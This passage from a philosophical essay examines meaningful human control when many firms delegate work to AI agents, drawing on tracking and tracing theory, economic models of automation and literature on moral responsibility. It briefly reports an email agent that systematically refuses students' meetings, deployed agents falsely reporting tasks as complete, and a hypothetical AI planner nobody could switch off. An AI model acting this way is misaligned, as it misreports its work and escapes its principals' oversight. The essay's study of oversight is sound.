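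Veluwenkamp also worries that normative reasons may belong to nobody in particular. Some reasons refer back to the person who has them, and philosophers call these *agent-relative*. For example, I have a reason to visit my mother that you don't have, because she is my mother. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*, which means they apply to anyone in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians, who hold that we should produce as much happiness as possible, think all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

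When a self-driving car brakes for a child, the driver, the designer and the legislator all have the same reason to want it to stop, because the child would otherwise be hurt. The car tracks this reason, but that doesn't tell us which of them is responsible for what the car does. Veluwenkamp concludes that if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play an important role in showing who is responsible. He thinks a standard introduced to deal with responsibility gaps ought to show this.

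He describes three ways out:

- Deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral. This would be costly, he thinks, because many moral theories are committed to it.
- Let systems track motivating reasons after all, since a state of mind always belongs to someone. The standard could then no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility for its plausibility.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Systems would still have to respond to the right reasons and facts, but only tracing would determine who answers for them. Veluwenkamp finds this the most plausible.

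The last option seems right, and it may require giving up less than it appears to. The passages Veluwenkamp quotes to show that tracking assigns responsibility come from later work on the proximity scale and on truck platoons, in which lorries drive in an automated convoy. Under the 2018 account, a system could already track the reasons of almost anyone along the chain, and tracing was the main way to connect the system to a responsible person. However, under this option, if tracing fails, nothing else in the theory can identify who should be held responsible.

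### An agenda set in advance

AI agents make it harder to say when a person should exercise control, because they take long series of small actions with no obvious moment to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose the benefit of having an agent.

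Over one week the agent turns down a number of meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent disproportionately refuses those who want supervision. The group leader cares about mentoring and would never have chosen this, but couldn't see the pattern from any single refusal. The leader might notice it by reading summaries afterwards, but by then the students would already have lost their meetings.

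Baum and colleagues propose that the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it she sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. For as long as she uses the agent, she checks the record of what it did against the agenda and revises the agenda to cover what she had left out. A human assistant would pick up many of her distal reasons through training and conversation, but she can't count on an AI agent to do so and has to make them explicit.

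This places demands on the technology as well as on her. She must be able to express reasons that allow for exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. People must be able to read the agent's record against the agenda and see patterns across many actions. Her revisions must reach the agent quickly and change what it does. Baum and colleagues admit that the evidence so far is sobering, citing a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to provoke failures in deployed agents and catalogued eleven kinds, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Baum and colleagues respond that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents where the technology cannot meet these demands.

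They accept Veluwenkamp's point that tracking concerns normative reasons, and they answer his worry about ownership by appealing to roles. Mentoring is a reason for the group leader because she supervises these students, and confidentiality is a reason for her because she belongs to this institution. Even if the ultimate grounds for confidentiality apply to everyone, they are on the agenda because of her position, so the reasons the agent tracks are hers.

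A utilitarian could reply that a role is only a convenient division of labour, and that everyone still has the same reason to see that the students get help. The practical proposal would still work, because a division of labour is enough to tell us whom to ask when something goes wrong. But then her role identifies the responsible person and tracking adds little, so the reply is closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than it first seems. Baum and colleagues also accept that the proposal works only where there is a principal with a role whose reasons the system tracks.

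In their view, the principal's role also determines what she must answer for if things go wrong. If the agent causes a kind of harm that her role obliged her to guard against, she must account for it even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen it, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, since she may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If she did everything properly but the technology failed to carry out her agenda, the provider must answer for the harm too. Both can be fully answerable, just as two people can each be fully responsible for one act.

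### What counts as a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven often use "system" to mean more than a machine. In their account of tracking, the system whose behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons includes its human operators. They also consider appropriate social and legal rules a necessary part of the "socio-technical system" that keeps a weapon under control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use "human-AI system" for humans and algorithms that interact during operation, and they want designers to also take account of the organisations, policies and laws around it.

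In one of their two scenarios, an employer screens job applicants with AI software that scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in video interviews. All applicants who score above the employer's threshold go through to the next round. The software learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer hopes it will make the workforce more diverse, but neither the employer nor the applicants receive any explanation of the scores. If the software favoured people who resembled the existing staff, it would be tracking the wrong property, like the classifier that relied on the snow, and the employer could easily miss this.

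Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that would help. Designers should set explicit moral limits on the situations in which the system operates. The humans and the AI should have compatible representations of what they are dealing with. People's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible. An employer could do all of this for its own software. But suppose every employer in a region uses similar software, and it turns the same people down everywhere. The group leader can discover how her agent treats students because one person can read the whole record. No single employer's record would show that these applicants had been shut out of work altogether.

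Researchers on road traffic have extended the system beyond the machine. Calvert describes how he and his colleagues treat the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment as parts of one automated driving system, and score how far each person involved can exert meaningful control over it. Designers and regulators count as controllers too, because they can influence vehicles from a distance by changing how the vehicles work or the rules they must follow. However, these people are still supposed to control an automated vehicle, with the other traffic around it. Even in the 2018 paper on truck platoons that Veluwenkamp quotes, drivers are responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. A traffic jam would be a closer parallel to an economy, because it arises from many drivers' decisions and none of them wants it.

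Calvert also reports Merel Ekelhof's (2019) argument that control in military decision-making is distributed, so people can exercise it without any direct link to the weapon, and that an adequate process has to recognise this. Planners, lawyers and intelligence officers may all shape an attack before anyone launches it. On this view, the whole process of choosing targets needs to be under control, including the weapon.

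Asking whether an economy could also count as a system goes beyond what these writers set out to do, but size alone doesn't rule it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of "system levels" between a person and the effects, and Calvert means his framework to apply to any kind of autonomous technology. An economy also consists of people, machines and rules, and we can ask whether its results respond to human reasons, such as whether the number of driving jobs in a region would be different if people had good reason to want it to be.

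But unlike an economy, traffic and targeting are arrangements that somebody set up for a purpose and could recognise as failing. A targeting process exists to carry out a military mission, and a public authority builds the roads and sets the rules for using them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven brought machines into the theory by treating them as part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and nobody acts through a whole economy. The agents of the box maker, the supermarket and the haulage firm form three mechanisms, each with a different principal. Baum and colleagues explicitly leave aside cases with several principals and cases in which the principal is an institution, so their account does not yet cover even the box maker on its own.

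If an economy is not a system, tracking and tracing do not apply to its overall results. Every firm's AI could then meet both conditions while the firms together produced something everybody had good reason to reject, and the theory would give no grounds for complaint. That would be a strange result for a standard meant to preserve human responsibility when machines act for people. It seems better to test the economy as if it were a system, even though this stretches the theory. Tracking still applies fairly well, because we can ask what an outcome responds to without knowing whose it is. Tracing is harder to apply, since it requires a person in the system's "design history or use context", and it is not clear that an economy has either.

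## Tracking when many parties delegate

Suppose we treat an economy as a system and ask whether its results respond to human reasons. In the most favourable case, every firm's AI passes this test on its own. Each agent knows what its principal wants, reads the facts correctly, and would behave differently if the principal had reason to want something else. The economy as a whole can still fail the test, as a small invented example shows.

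### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms share a town, and each can gain £3 million a year by handing some of its work to an AI agent. Each delegation also costs every firm, including the one that delegates, an amount c. We can think of c as lost sales, because people who lose their jobs buy less from all ten firms.

If k firms delegate, each of them ends up with 3 − kc, and each firm that doesn't delegate ends up with −kc. Delegating makes a firm better off by 3 − c whatever the other nine do, so if c is below 3, all ten delegate and each ends up with 3 − 10c. Each would have had 0 if none had delegated, so all ten are worse off when c is between 0.3 and 3.

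| Cost c to each firm of one delegation | Firms that delegate | Result for each firm | Result if none delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 10 | −26 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test for tracking is whether the outcome would have been different if the reasons had been different. If c rises from 0.5 to 2.9, because the harm grows or people come to mind it more, each firm's loss rises from 2 to 26, but all ten still delegate. While c stays between 0.3 and 3, the reason against the outcome can become up to ten times stronger without changing it.

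Yet no agent has failed its principal. Suppose each agent checks every week whether its firm would do better without it, and hands the work back if so. When c is 2.9, the agent correctly reports that the firm would lose another 0.1 by taking the work back. When c reaches 3.1, it hands the work back. The agent responds to what its firm cares about, which is how the firm's own choice affects the firm.

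The outcome does eventually respond to c, since everyone stops delegating once c passes 3. Alfred Mele's Fred is similar, since he would leave his house only if it caught fire. The outcome is also right at both ends of the table, much as the wolf classifier was right about every picture with the usual background. Each firm compares 3 with c, which gives the correct answer when the harm is very small or very large, but the firms' joint interest depends on whether 3 is greater than 10c.

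### The general form

With n firms, a gain of b for each firm that delegates, and a cost of c to every firm, a firm delegates when c is less than b. The firms are jointly worse off when nc is greater than b. So the outcome fails to track the harm whenever

b/n < c < b.

A single firm has no such range, because it bears all the harm from its choice. With two firms, the range of c runs from half of b to b, and with a thousand firms it runs from a thousandth of b to b. As the number of parties grows, a smaller harm makes the joint result a mistake, but no one stops until the harm reaches b.

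*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model with the same structure. Several identical firms each choose what share of their workforce to replace with AI. A firm saves s on each task it automates. The displaced worker loses a wage and recovers part of it through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent some of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by ℓ. All N firms sell at one market price, so the loss is spread evenly and the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of it.

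If every task is equally easy to automate, each firm automates everything when s is greater than ℓ/N, but automation raises the firms' joint profit only when s is greater than ℓ. When s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each firm earns more by automating, regardless of what the others do, but all would earn more if none automated. Substituting b for s and c for ℓ/N gives the range above. In the town, each extra firm adds another victim, so the total harm grows, whereas in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model extra firms split a fixed loss into smaller shares. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce everyone's sales, so ignorance can't cause the trap.

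In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may automate only some tasks, and the share they automate responds slightly to the harm. Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and workers spend half their income on the industry's goods and recover 30% of any wages they lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values for illustration, except for the number of firms. With the difficulty of automating also set as in their illustrations, their formulas imply that the firms replace 66.5% of their workers, while replacing 35% would maximise their joint profits. If laid-off workers instead recover only 10% of their lost wages, the rate that maximises joint profits falls by ten points, to 25%, while the actual rate falls by one point, to 65.5%.

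So the aggregate responds to the harm a tenth as strongly as the firms' joint interest requires, and with a hundred firms it would respond a hundredth as strongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the required responsiveness to vary with the setting. They think a care robot should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot should. How closely an economy should respond to job losses is a similar judgment, but a tenth seems low.

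I am less convinced by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that workers and owners both lose. They measure the loss in profits and wages, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In their basic model, prices fall with demand because each firm makes the same amount of output however much it automates. They also show that the result reverses, and competing firms automate too little, if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. They doubt that this will happen, because displaced workers in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The argument about tracking requires only a harm that falls mostly on people other than the firm deciding whether to cause it.

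The ten-firm example is heavily simplified. Real firms differ in size and in what they gain from delegating, they decide at different times, and their delegation may benefit others, for instance through cheaper goods. The harm in the example falls only on firms, but in a real town much of it would fall on people who don't own one. Counting them would make the failure worse, since the firms would bear an even smaller share of the harm. The example also leaves out agreements between firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that these would have to be binding to help much, because a firm that has promised to hold back still gains by automating.

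### Would better motives help?

A more serious objection is that the agents were not tracking the right reasons in the first place, so it is no surprise that the whole fails. When c is 0.5, a firm that delegates gains 3 and causes a total cost of 5, of which 4.5 falls on the other nine firms. If its agent tracked normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp thinks it should, the agent would presumably count that 4.5, and the firm would not delegate.

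This is right about the example, but better motives do not remove the problem in general. Suppose instead that there is no harm if only one firm delegates, but once two or more do, the ten firms together suffer a harm of 40, which does not grow if more join in. Suppose also that every firm now cares only about the total for all ten. If nine firms have already delegated, the tenth can't prevent the harm, and delegating adds 3 to the total, so it rightly delegates. The same is true of each firm when the other nine delegate. The total is then 30 − 40, or −10, although it would have been 0 if all had held back.

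Firms like these could escape by talking to each other, since none would want to break the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise distinguish coordination failures, which communication can solve, from the trap they describe, which it cannot. But until the ten firms talk, each responds correctly to the moral reasons in its situation, and together they produce a result they all regret. So even on the more demanding reading of what each firm should track, tracking by every firm does not guarantee tracking by the group.

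### Prices as a way of tracking

Economists have long argued that prices make an economy respond to people's reasons even when nobody controls it. Hayek (1945) gave one of the best-known versions of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge a good economic plan would need never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle, but nobody could put such facts into statistics for a central planner without losing the details that matter. The problem is therefore how to use what scattered people know for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

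Hayek's example is tin. When a new use for tin appears or a source of it is lost, the price rises and people who use tin economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those, and the effects spread through the economy. Most of these people never learn what happened. They watch a few prices, as an engineer watches a few dials. He describes the price system as "a system of telecommunications".

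In Hayek's tin example, the price system tracks human wants impressively well, although no one controls the outcome and hardly anyone knows why it changed. If the new use for tin had not appeared, the price would not have risen and people would not have cut back. If buyers had wanted tin more urgently and bid more for it, people would have cut back further. Hayek concedes that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid, but the tracking condition does not require perfection.

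AI agents might even make prices work better. The box maker's agent passed on the higher price of paper by the afternoon, whereas a busy manager might have taken a month. An agent with data on its firm's stock and machines could act on the kind of local detail Hayek described. If he is right, economy-wide delegation could make economic results respond more closely to what people want.

However, Hayek also stresses that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce. A hospital's new need for tin and a fashion for tin ornaments raise the price equally if the buyers bid the same amount. This saves everyone a lot of trouble for most purposes, but the tracking condition concerns moral reasons, and anyone who sees only the price can't tell whether a strong moral reason or a whim lies behind it.

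### Harms without a price

Suppose the smelter producing the extra tin fills a neighbouring village with smoke. The price of tin covers the ore, fuel and wages, but not the damage to the villagers' washing. If the villagers come to hate the smoke twice as much, the price and output of tin will stay the same. The harm that the ten firms do to each other is similar, because each firm bears only its own share of the harm when it delegates.

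The standard remedy is to put a price on the harm. If a town council charged each firm 9c for delegating, the cost to the other nine, each firm would compare its gain of 3 with 10c. It would delegate only when c was below 0.3, so the outcome would track the harm with the same agents as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax of this kind on each automated task. It is the only one of the six policies they compare that closes the gap completely.

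But the remedy does not show that markets track such harms by themselves, because somebody outside the market has to estimate c and set the charge. Hayek's own argument gives reason to doubt that an outsider can do this well. The value of c depends on how layoffs affect thousands of households, and he thought no central authority could collect such scattered knowledge. A rough charge might still be much better than none. If c is really 0.5 and a council guessed 0.3, it would charge 2.7. Delegating would then cost a firm 3.2 in all, and none of the ten would do it.

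The harm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model also shows that information isn't all that matters. Firms in the model learn about the lost demand through the price, which falls for all of them. A firm can see this and still have no reason to stop, because its own restraint would recover only a small part of its lost revenue.

### Wants without money

Prices also respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. Suppose two people want the same sheet of tin. One wants it for an ornamental roof and will pay 100. The other needs it to make cooking pots but has only 20, so the tin goes to the roof. It would still go there if the need for pots became five times as urgent, because the second person would still have only 20. As in the ten-firm example, a person's reasons can grow much stronger without affecting the outcome, but here the cause is a lack of money.

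As Hayek says, each person may know better than anyone else how important their own ends are. But to decide who gets the tin, we also have to compare different people's ends, and prices compare them by what each person is willing and able to pay. A defender of prices can reply that this is a complaint about who has money. On this view, if we think the second person should be able to afford cooking pots, we should give her some income and let prices determine who gets the tin.

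I think this answers the example of the tin well, but it is less complete when delegation itself changes who has money. Many people depend on wages, so if delegation reduces their wages, their wants will count for less in the market. An income paid to everybody would partly reverse this. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it would not change how many jobs firms automate, because it adds the same amount to demand whether or not they automate. They add that they are not judging every design of basic income.

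Giving workers a share of profits does slightly better in the model, since a firm then loses a little more when it lays people off. But even if the ten firms in the calculation above gave workers all their profits, the gap between the actual rate of automation and the best joint rate would narrow only from 31.5 points to about 29. So a society could give everyone enough money to influence the market as consumers, and the total amount of delegation could still hardly respond to the harm it caused.

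### When people want different things

The ten-firm example has so far counted only the firms' own interests. But the same numbers could apply to ten shops in a price war. Each shop gains 3 by cutting its prices, each cut costs all ten shops c in lost profits, and all ten end up worse off than if they had kept their prices high. Their customers benefit from the lower prices, and governments forbid shops to agree on high prices partly for the customers' sake. The outcome tracks the customers' interest quite well, but not the shops' joint interest. So we have to decide whose reasons are relevant before we can tell whether an aggregate outcome tracks them.

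Presumably it should track everyone's, but people may disagree in a way that leaves nothing definite to track. Suppose three people in the town have to decide whether to ban firms from handing driving jobs to AI, limit the practice, or leave it unrestricted.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Ban | Limit | Free |
| Shopkeeper | Limit | Free | Ban |
| Haulage owner | Free | Ban | Limit |

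The haulage owner ranks a limit last because she would then have to pay for both the software and a full set of drivers.

The driver and the haulage owner prefer a ban to a limit, the driver and the shopkeeper prefer a limit to leaving firms free, and the shopkeeper and the haulage owner prefer leaving firms free to a ban. So whichever policy the town adopts, two of the three people would rather have another one on the list. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in the eighteenth century. The tracking test is whether the outcome would change if the town wanted something different, but in this case majority voting does not determine what the town wants.

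Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a procedure that would turn any set of individual rankings into a coherent group ranking. He required it to respect unanimous preferences, to give no single person the power to settle every question, and to rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that no procedure meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases.

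It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because cycles seem to be rare in real elections. They can't arise in majority votes among an odd number of people if everyone arranges the options along the same line, from strict to permissive, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. The haulage owner breaks this pattern because she dislikes the middle option. The ten firms, however, agree with one another. When c is 0.5, they would all prefer no delegation to the result they get, so any procedure that respects unanimous preferences would rank no delegation higher. The firms therefore can't excuse that result on the grounds that groups sometimes lack a common ranking.

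We might also escape the cycle by asking how strongly people feel, since the driver may stand to lose her living and the shopkeeper only a few pounds. Adding up such losses would give a ranking, but we would need a unit for comparing one person's loss with another's. Money is the most convenient unit, and if we measure losses by what people would pay to avoid them, the person with only 20 for her cooking pots loses out again.

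*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes to build collective decisions into the development and deployment of AI. It treats AI systems as social choice functions, which are rules that turn many people's preferences into one choice, so that researchers can assess them with the criteria that voting theorists already use. The paper presents this as a first step. The approach could help when many people share one system, but it would not get the ten firms out of their trap. If each firm's staff voted on its agent's instructions and chose what was best for their firm, they would still weigh a gain of 3 against a cost of c.

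### A target without a controller

Perhaps the economy should track good reasons, regardless of what people prefer. On Veluwenkamp's reading these reasons are facts, so they would give the economy something definite to track even when majority votes form a cycle. If two hundred families would lose their livelihoods under a policy, that counts against it however the three voters rank it.

People would still find it hard to agree on what these facts require. Baum and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, accept that reasonable people who think carefully and in good faith may give their agents different instructions even for similar jobs. Disagreement about a whole economy is bound to be wider. But this is a problem of knowledge, and we could make some progress on it, since people can be confident that a town should avoid certain results without agreeing on which result is best.

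The deeper difficulty is that a system can track the right reasons without being under human control. A single AI planner could run the whole economy and happen to respond correctly to every normative reason, even though nobody could instruct it or switch it off. Its results would be excellent, but no person would have any part in producing them. Requiring the planner to respond to *human* moral reasons does not exclude this case if, as Veluwenkamp worries, those reasons belong to nobody in particular.

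### A role without a holder

Baum and colleagues connect reasons to people through roles, as with the group leader's commitment to mentoring. If we do the same with the ten firms, each manager's role is to look after her own firm. When c is 0.5, her role gives her a reason to mind the loss of 0.5 to her firm, but not the other 4.5, which falls on the nine firms she does not manage. The managers of those firms have a reason to mind that loss, but they can't reverse her decision. So if roles stop at the boundaries of firms, tying reasons to roles produces the original result again.

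We could widen the managers' roles so that each also owes something to the town. Each would then compare 3 with 10c and hold back whenever c was above 0.3. If all ten did so, they would escape the loss. But a manager who held back alone when c was 0.5 would lower her own firm's result from −2 to −4.5 and raise the other nine firms' results from −2 to −1.5. The town would benefit, since the other firms would gain 4.5 between them and hers would lose 2.5, but her firm might go out of business if she kept doing it.

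A finance minister or the head of a central bank has a role that covers more of the economy and may have reason to care about the total, but she did not hand over the firms' decisions and does not write their agents' instructions. She is not the principal of an economy in the way that the group leader is the principal of her agent. Baum and colleagues think their account could be extended to several principals, with agendas distributed among them and inspection at more than one level, but they do not work this out. For the ten firms, such an agenda would have to limit how many may delegate, and none of the ten managers has a role that entitles her to set that limit for the others.

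## Tracing when many parties delegate

When c is 0.5 and all ten firms delegate, they lose a total of 20. The tracing condition requires at least one person who is in a position to understand a system's effects and to see that others may fairly blame her for them. Each manager may well meet both parts of the condition for her own firm's agent, but it is much less clear that anybody meets them for the total loss.

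### Four candidates

The most obvious person to ask is a manager who deployed one of the agents. She probably knows how it behaves and can see her own firm's sales, but in a real town she would have to guess at the rest. Also, no law or custom makes a box maker's manager answerable for the town's economy, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that whether we can fairly see someone as in control of an outcome depends partly on their position within a recognised system of duties.

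Blaming her for the whole loss anyway would put her in what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term for people who lack meaningful control over an outcome but are put in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that organisations similarly often blame whoever approved an action or was on call, even if that person had no authority to stop it. One remedy it gives is to move responsibility to the role that already has the controls, but no role in the town has them.

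The developer is the next candidate, if many of the firms use the same company's model. Its engineers understand the model better than any manager does, and its sales records show how widely firms use it, though it is unlikely to know how a lost driving job affects trade in one town. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that when operators are not at fault, accountability may shift upstream to designers who failed to understand the system. But these designers may have understood it well. Every agent did what its firm wanted, and the developer can say that the firms chose what to use the model for.

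A regulator's role comes closer to covering the total, because regulators exist to protect people from what firms do. But each is usually responsible for preventing one kind of harm. A competition authority looks for firms that collude, and the ten firms haven't colluded. A labour inspector checks how firms treat the people they employ, not how many they employ. Regulators also tend to learn about the total late, from statistics for earlier months.

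Finally, an economist who studies the whole town may be the only person who can estimate c and work out what happens if all ten firms delegate. But she didn't design or deploy any of the agents, so she isn't among the people the condition covers. The townspeople could fairly criticise her for a careless forecast, or for withholding a good one, but not for the loss.

| Candidate | Understands the aggregate effect? | Has a role that makes them answerable for it? |
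|---|---|---|
| Manager who deploys an agent | Rarely, since she sees mainly her own firm | Only for her own firm's part |
| Developer whose model many firms use | Partly, since it knows the model and how widely firms use it | For faults in the model, not for its customers' choices |
| Regulator | Partly, and usually late | For the harms in her remit, which may not include this one |
| Economist who studies the whole | Better than the others | No |

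In the town, the economist has the knowledge and the managers made the decisions. This is a larger version of the split between the programmers who knew the weapon's limits and the commanders who answered for its use.

The larger gap is harder to close, though. Better training could have given the commanders the knowledge they lacked, and a commander who understood the weapon's limits could decide not to launch it. But if the economist taught all ten managers what she knows, each could still withdraw only her own agent. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automate even though they know exactly how layoffs reduce everyone's sales.

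Perhaps no single person needs both the knowledge and the authority to act. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses technology for managing crises, allows "a responsible human or institution" to satisfy the tracing condition, so an agency that employed both the economist and the regulator might pass. But if the economist regards the decision as the regulator's business and the regulator doesn't read her reports, the agency has all the knowledge and authority it needs and still does nothing. So even if institutions count, we have to ask whether anyone inside makes sure that the knowledge reaches the person who can act on it.

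### Tracing back to an earlier choice

None of the four is responsible for the total when it happens. But a drunk driver isn't in control when he crashes either, and we trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink. Perhaps we could trace the town's loss back to when the managers signed the contracts for their agents.

This works for the driver because everybody knows what alcohol does to driving. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that in many other cases the person could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome at any suitable earlier time. He assumes that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen in this way. One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off long-serving staff in a rude and insensitive way. Jeff is now so inconsiderate that he arguably can't help it. He became like this at fifteen, when he started acting like a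 jerk on purpose because he thought girls preferred jerks. Most of us would blame Jeff for how he treated the staff, yet no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the requirement of foresight, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how we describe it. He couldn't have foreseen that he would fire these people on this day, or even that he would fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly because of the character he was acquiring, and they think this is enough for him to be responsible. Similarly, someone who chooses to get drunk can be responsible for what he does afterwards without knowing in advance exactly what it will be.

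If they are right, the managers have less of an excuse than it seems. The box maker's manager could have expected that other firms would hear the same sales pitch and find it as persuasive as she did, and that some people would lose work as a result, even though she couldn't have known that a haulage firm would withdraw six job adverts one afternoon.

However, a description this broad leaves out the scale of the harm. "Some people will lose work" is true whether six drivers or half the country lose their jobs. Jeff's rudeness to his staff is roughly the kind of thing he could have expected of himself, so little is lost by describing it broadly. But people fear economy-wide delegation mostly because of its size, and a manager who foresaw a few layoffs has not foreseen harm on that scale.

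She might still have a duty to consider the larger possibility. Another of Vargas's characters, Ruben, comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his small niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini say that he need only have foreseen that he *might* drop her. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, adds that the worse a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before someone should consider it. He compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station, one juggling watches borrowed from passers-by and the other glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but the second ought to think much harder about that risk. By the same reasoning, if delegation by every firm could do severe harm, managers should take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

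Timpe also warns against setting the bar too low, because almost any action could conceivably lead to something terrible. A manager who had to investigate every remote possibility could never buy any software. But the chance that many firms will delegate isn't remote when they all have the same reason to.

### What one manager controls

Fischer and Tognazzini hold that tracing must lead back to a time when the person could both foresee the outcome and control it. The driver who decides whether to drink settles whether he will be drunk at the wheel, but a manager who decides whether to delegate settles much less. If one of the ten managers had not delegated, the firms would have lost 18 between them instead of 20. Like Joan, who could choose only where in Washington the missile landed, she could change the harm but not prevent it.

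So we can trace a loss of 2 to each of the ten managers, and these losses add up to 20. In this example, it is reasonable to say that each manager is answerable for her part and that this accounts for the whole loss.

But the harms traced to each manager don't always add up to the total harm. In the other example, two or more delegations cause a harm of 40 that does not grow if more firms join in. When all ten have delegated, the total is −10. If one had held back, it would have been −13, so each manager can truthfully say that her decision made things better. Nor does it help to set aside the other nine, as Fischer and Ravizza set aside the other bullet when two assassins shoot the president at once, because a single delegation does no harm. Either way, each decision is innocent when judged on its own, so no part of the harm can be traced to any manager, even if they all foresaw it perfectly.

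If the firms had delegated one after another, the second would have triggered the harm, and we could trace it to that firm's manager. In a real economy, though, she could not know that her decision was the one that triggered it.

### Delegation by small steps

Delegation often involves no single decision like the driver's choice to drink. A firm may hand over its invoices one year and its shift rotas the next, then its prices, then its hiring. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) describes a closer case. Greg starts at a new school and gradually copies the obnoxious manners of the popular children, without ever deciding to become like them. By the time he has a career, the needs of people he considers beneath him no longer strike him as reasons to do anything. When his company asks him to propose job cuts, he searches out every possible cut in the hope of a slightly larger bonus.

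Shabo goes through twelve possible turning points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen what he would become, but still thinks Greg is to blame. At each stage Greg ignored reasons to be more considerate, which made him less able to notice later signs that something was wrong. Shabo imagines a second man with almost the same history, whose indifference stops short of complete incapacity. If we blame the second man for what he has become, it would be odd to excuse Greg, who is worse. Shabo suggests that we should require foresight only when an outcome depends on what someone does at a pivotal moment, as with the drunk driver. He doesn't claim to know whether this compromise will work.

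If it does, it would help with a single firm. Suppose a director receives complaints after each new delegation, ignores them, and delegates more. She could be responsible for a firm that no longer notices how it treats people, even if no one contract would have led her to expect it. This is harder to apply to a whole economy. Greg himself lives through every stage of his life, but in an economy different people take the early and late steps, often in different firms, so a manager who arrives in the fifth year hasn't ignored the warnings of the first.

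Some philosophers would rather do without tracing. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) describes Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like the drunk driver are responsible. According to Shabo, Andrew Khoury denies that we are blameworthy for the consequences of our actions at all, and treats consequences only as evidence of the attitude with which someone acted. Both views would make it easier to blame the managers. We could say that each was careless not to ask what the others were doing, without showing that she controlled the total. On Khoury's view, she would be just as much to blame if the others had held back. But on either view, each of the ten is blamed only for a small failure of care, and nobody answers for the loss of 20.

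### Whether public warnings are enough

The first part of the tracing condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" a system's possible effects. The economist could publish her estimate of c, with a clear account of what will happen if all ten firms delegate, and every manager could then read it. Several AI developers also issued public warnings in 2026, so managers can't easily say that nobody warned them. Perhaps such warnings satisfy the first part for everyone at once.

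Fischer and Tognazzini's discussion of another of Vargas's cases gives this some support. Paulina freezes in terror when an alligator approaches her two-year-old son in a Florida park, and the alligator kills him. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible for freezing, but they say that if she is, it is because she never looked into the local wildlife before taking him there. People have a poor excuse for not knowing something important that they could easily have found out.

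Timpe calls the earlier failure in such cases a "benighting act", a term from the philosopher Holly Smith. Someone fails to improve her knowledge, or damages it, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance. Delegating could itself be a benighting act. A manager who hires drivers in person hears from applicants that three other firms have stopped recruiting. Once an agent does the hiring, she may no longer hear this, and she would be partly to blame for not knowing it because she chose to delegate.

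A warning that AI may disrupt employment is too vague to help a manager much, as is a warning to a commander that a weapon may behave unexpectedly. Saxon's list for generals was useful because it contained specific things to find out, such as whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. A comparable warning for managers would have to include a rough estimate of how many firms could delegate before the harm outweighed the gain, along with the reasoning behind it. Managers may also hear contradictory forecasts and have no way to tell which to believe.

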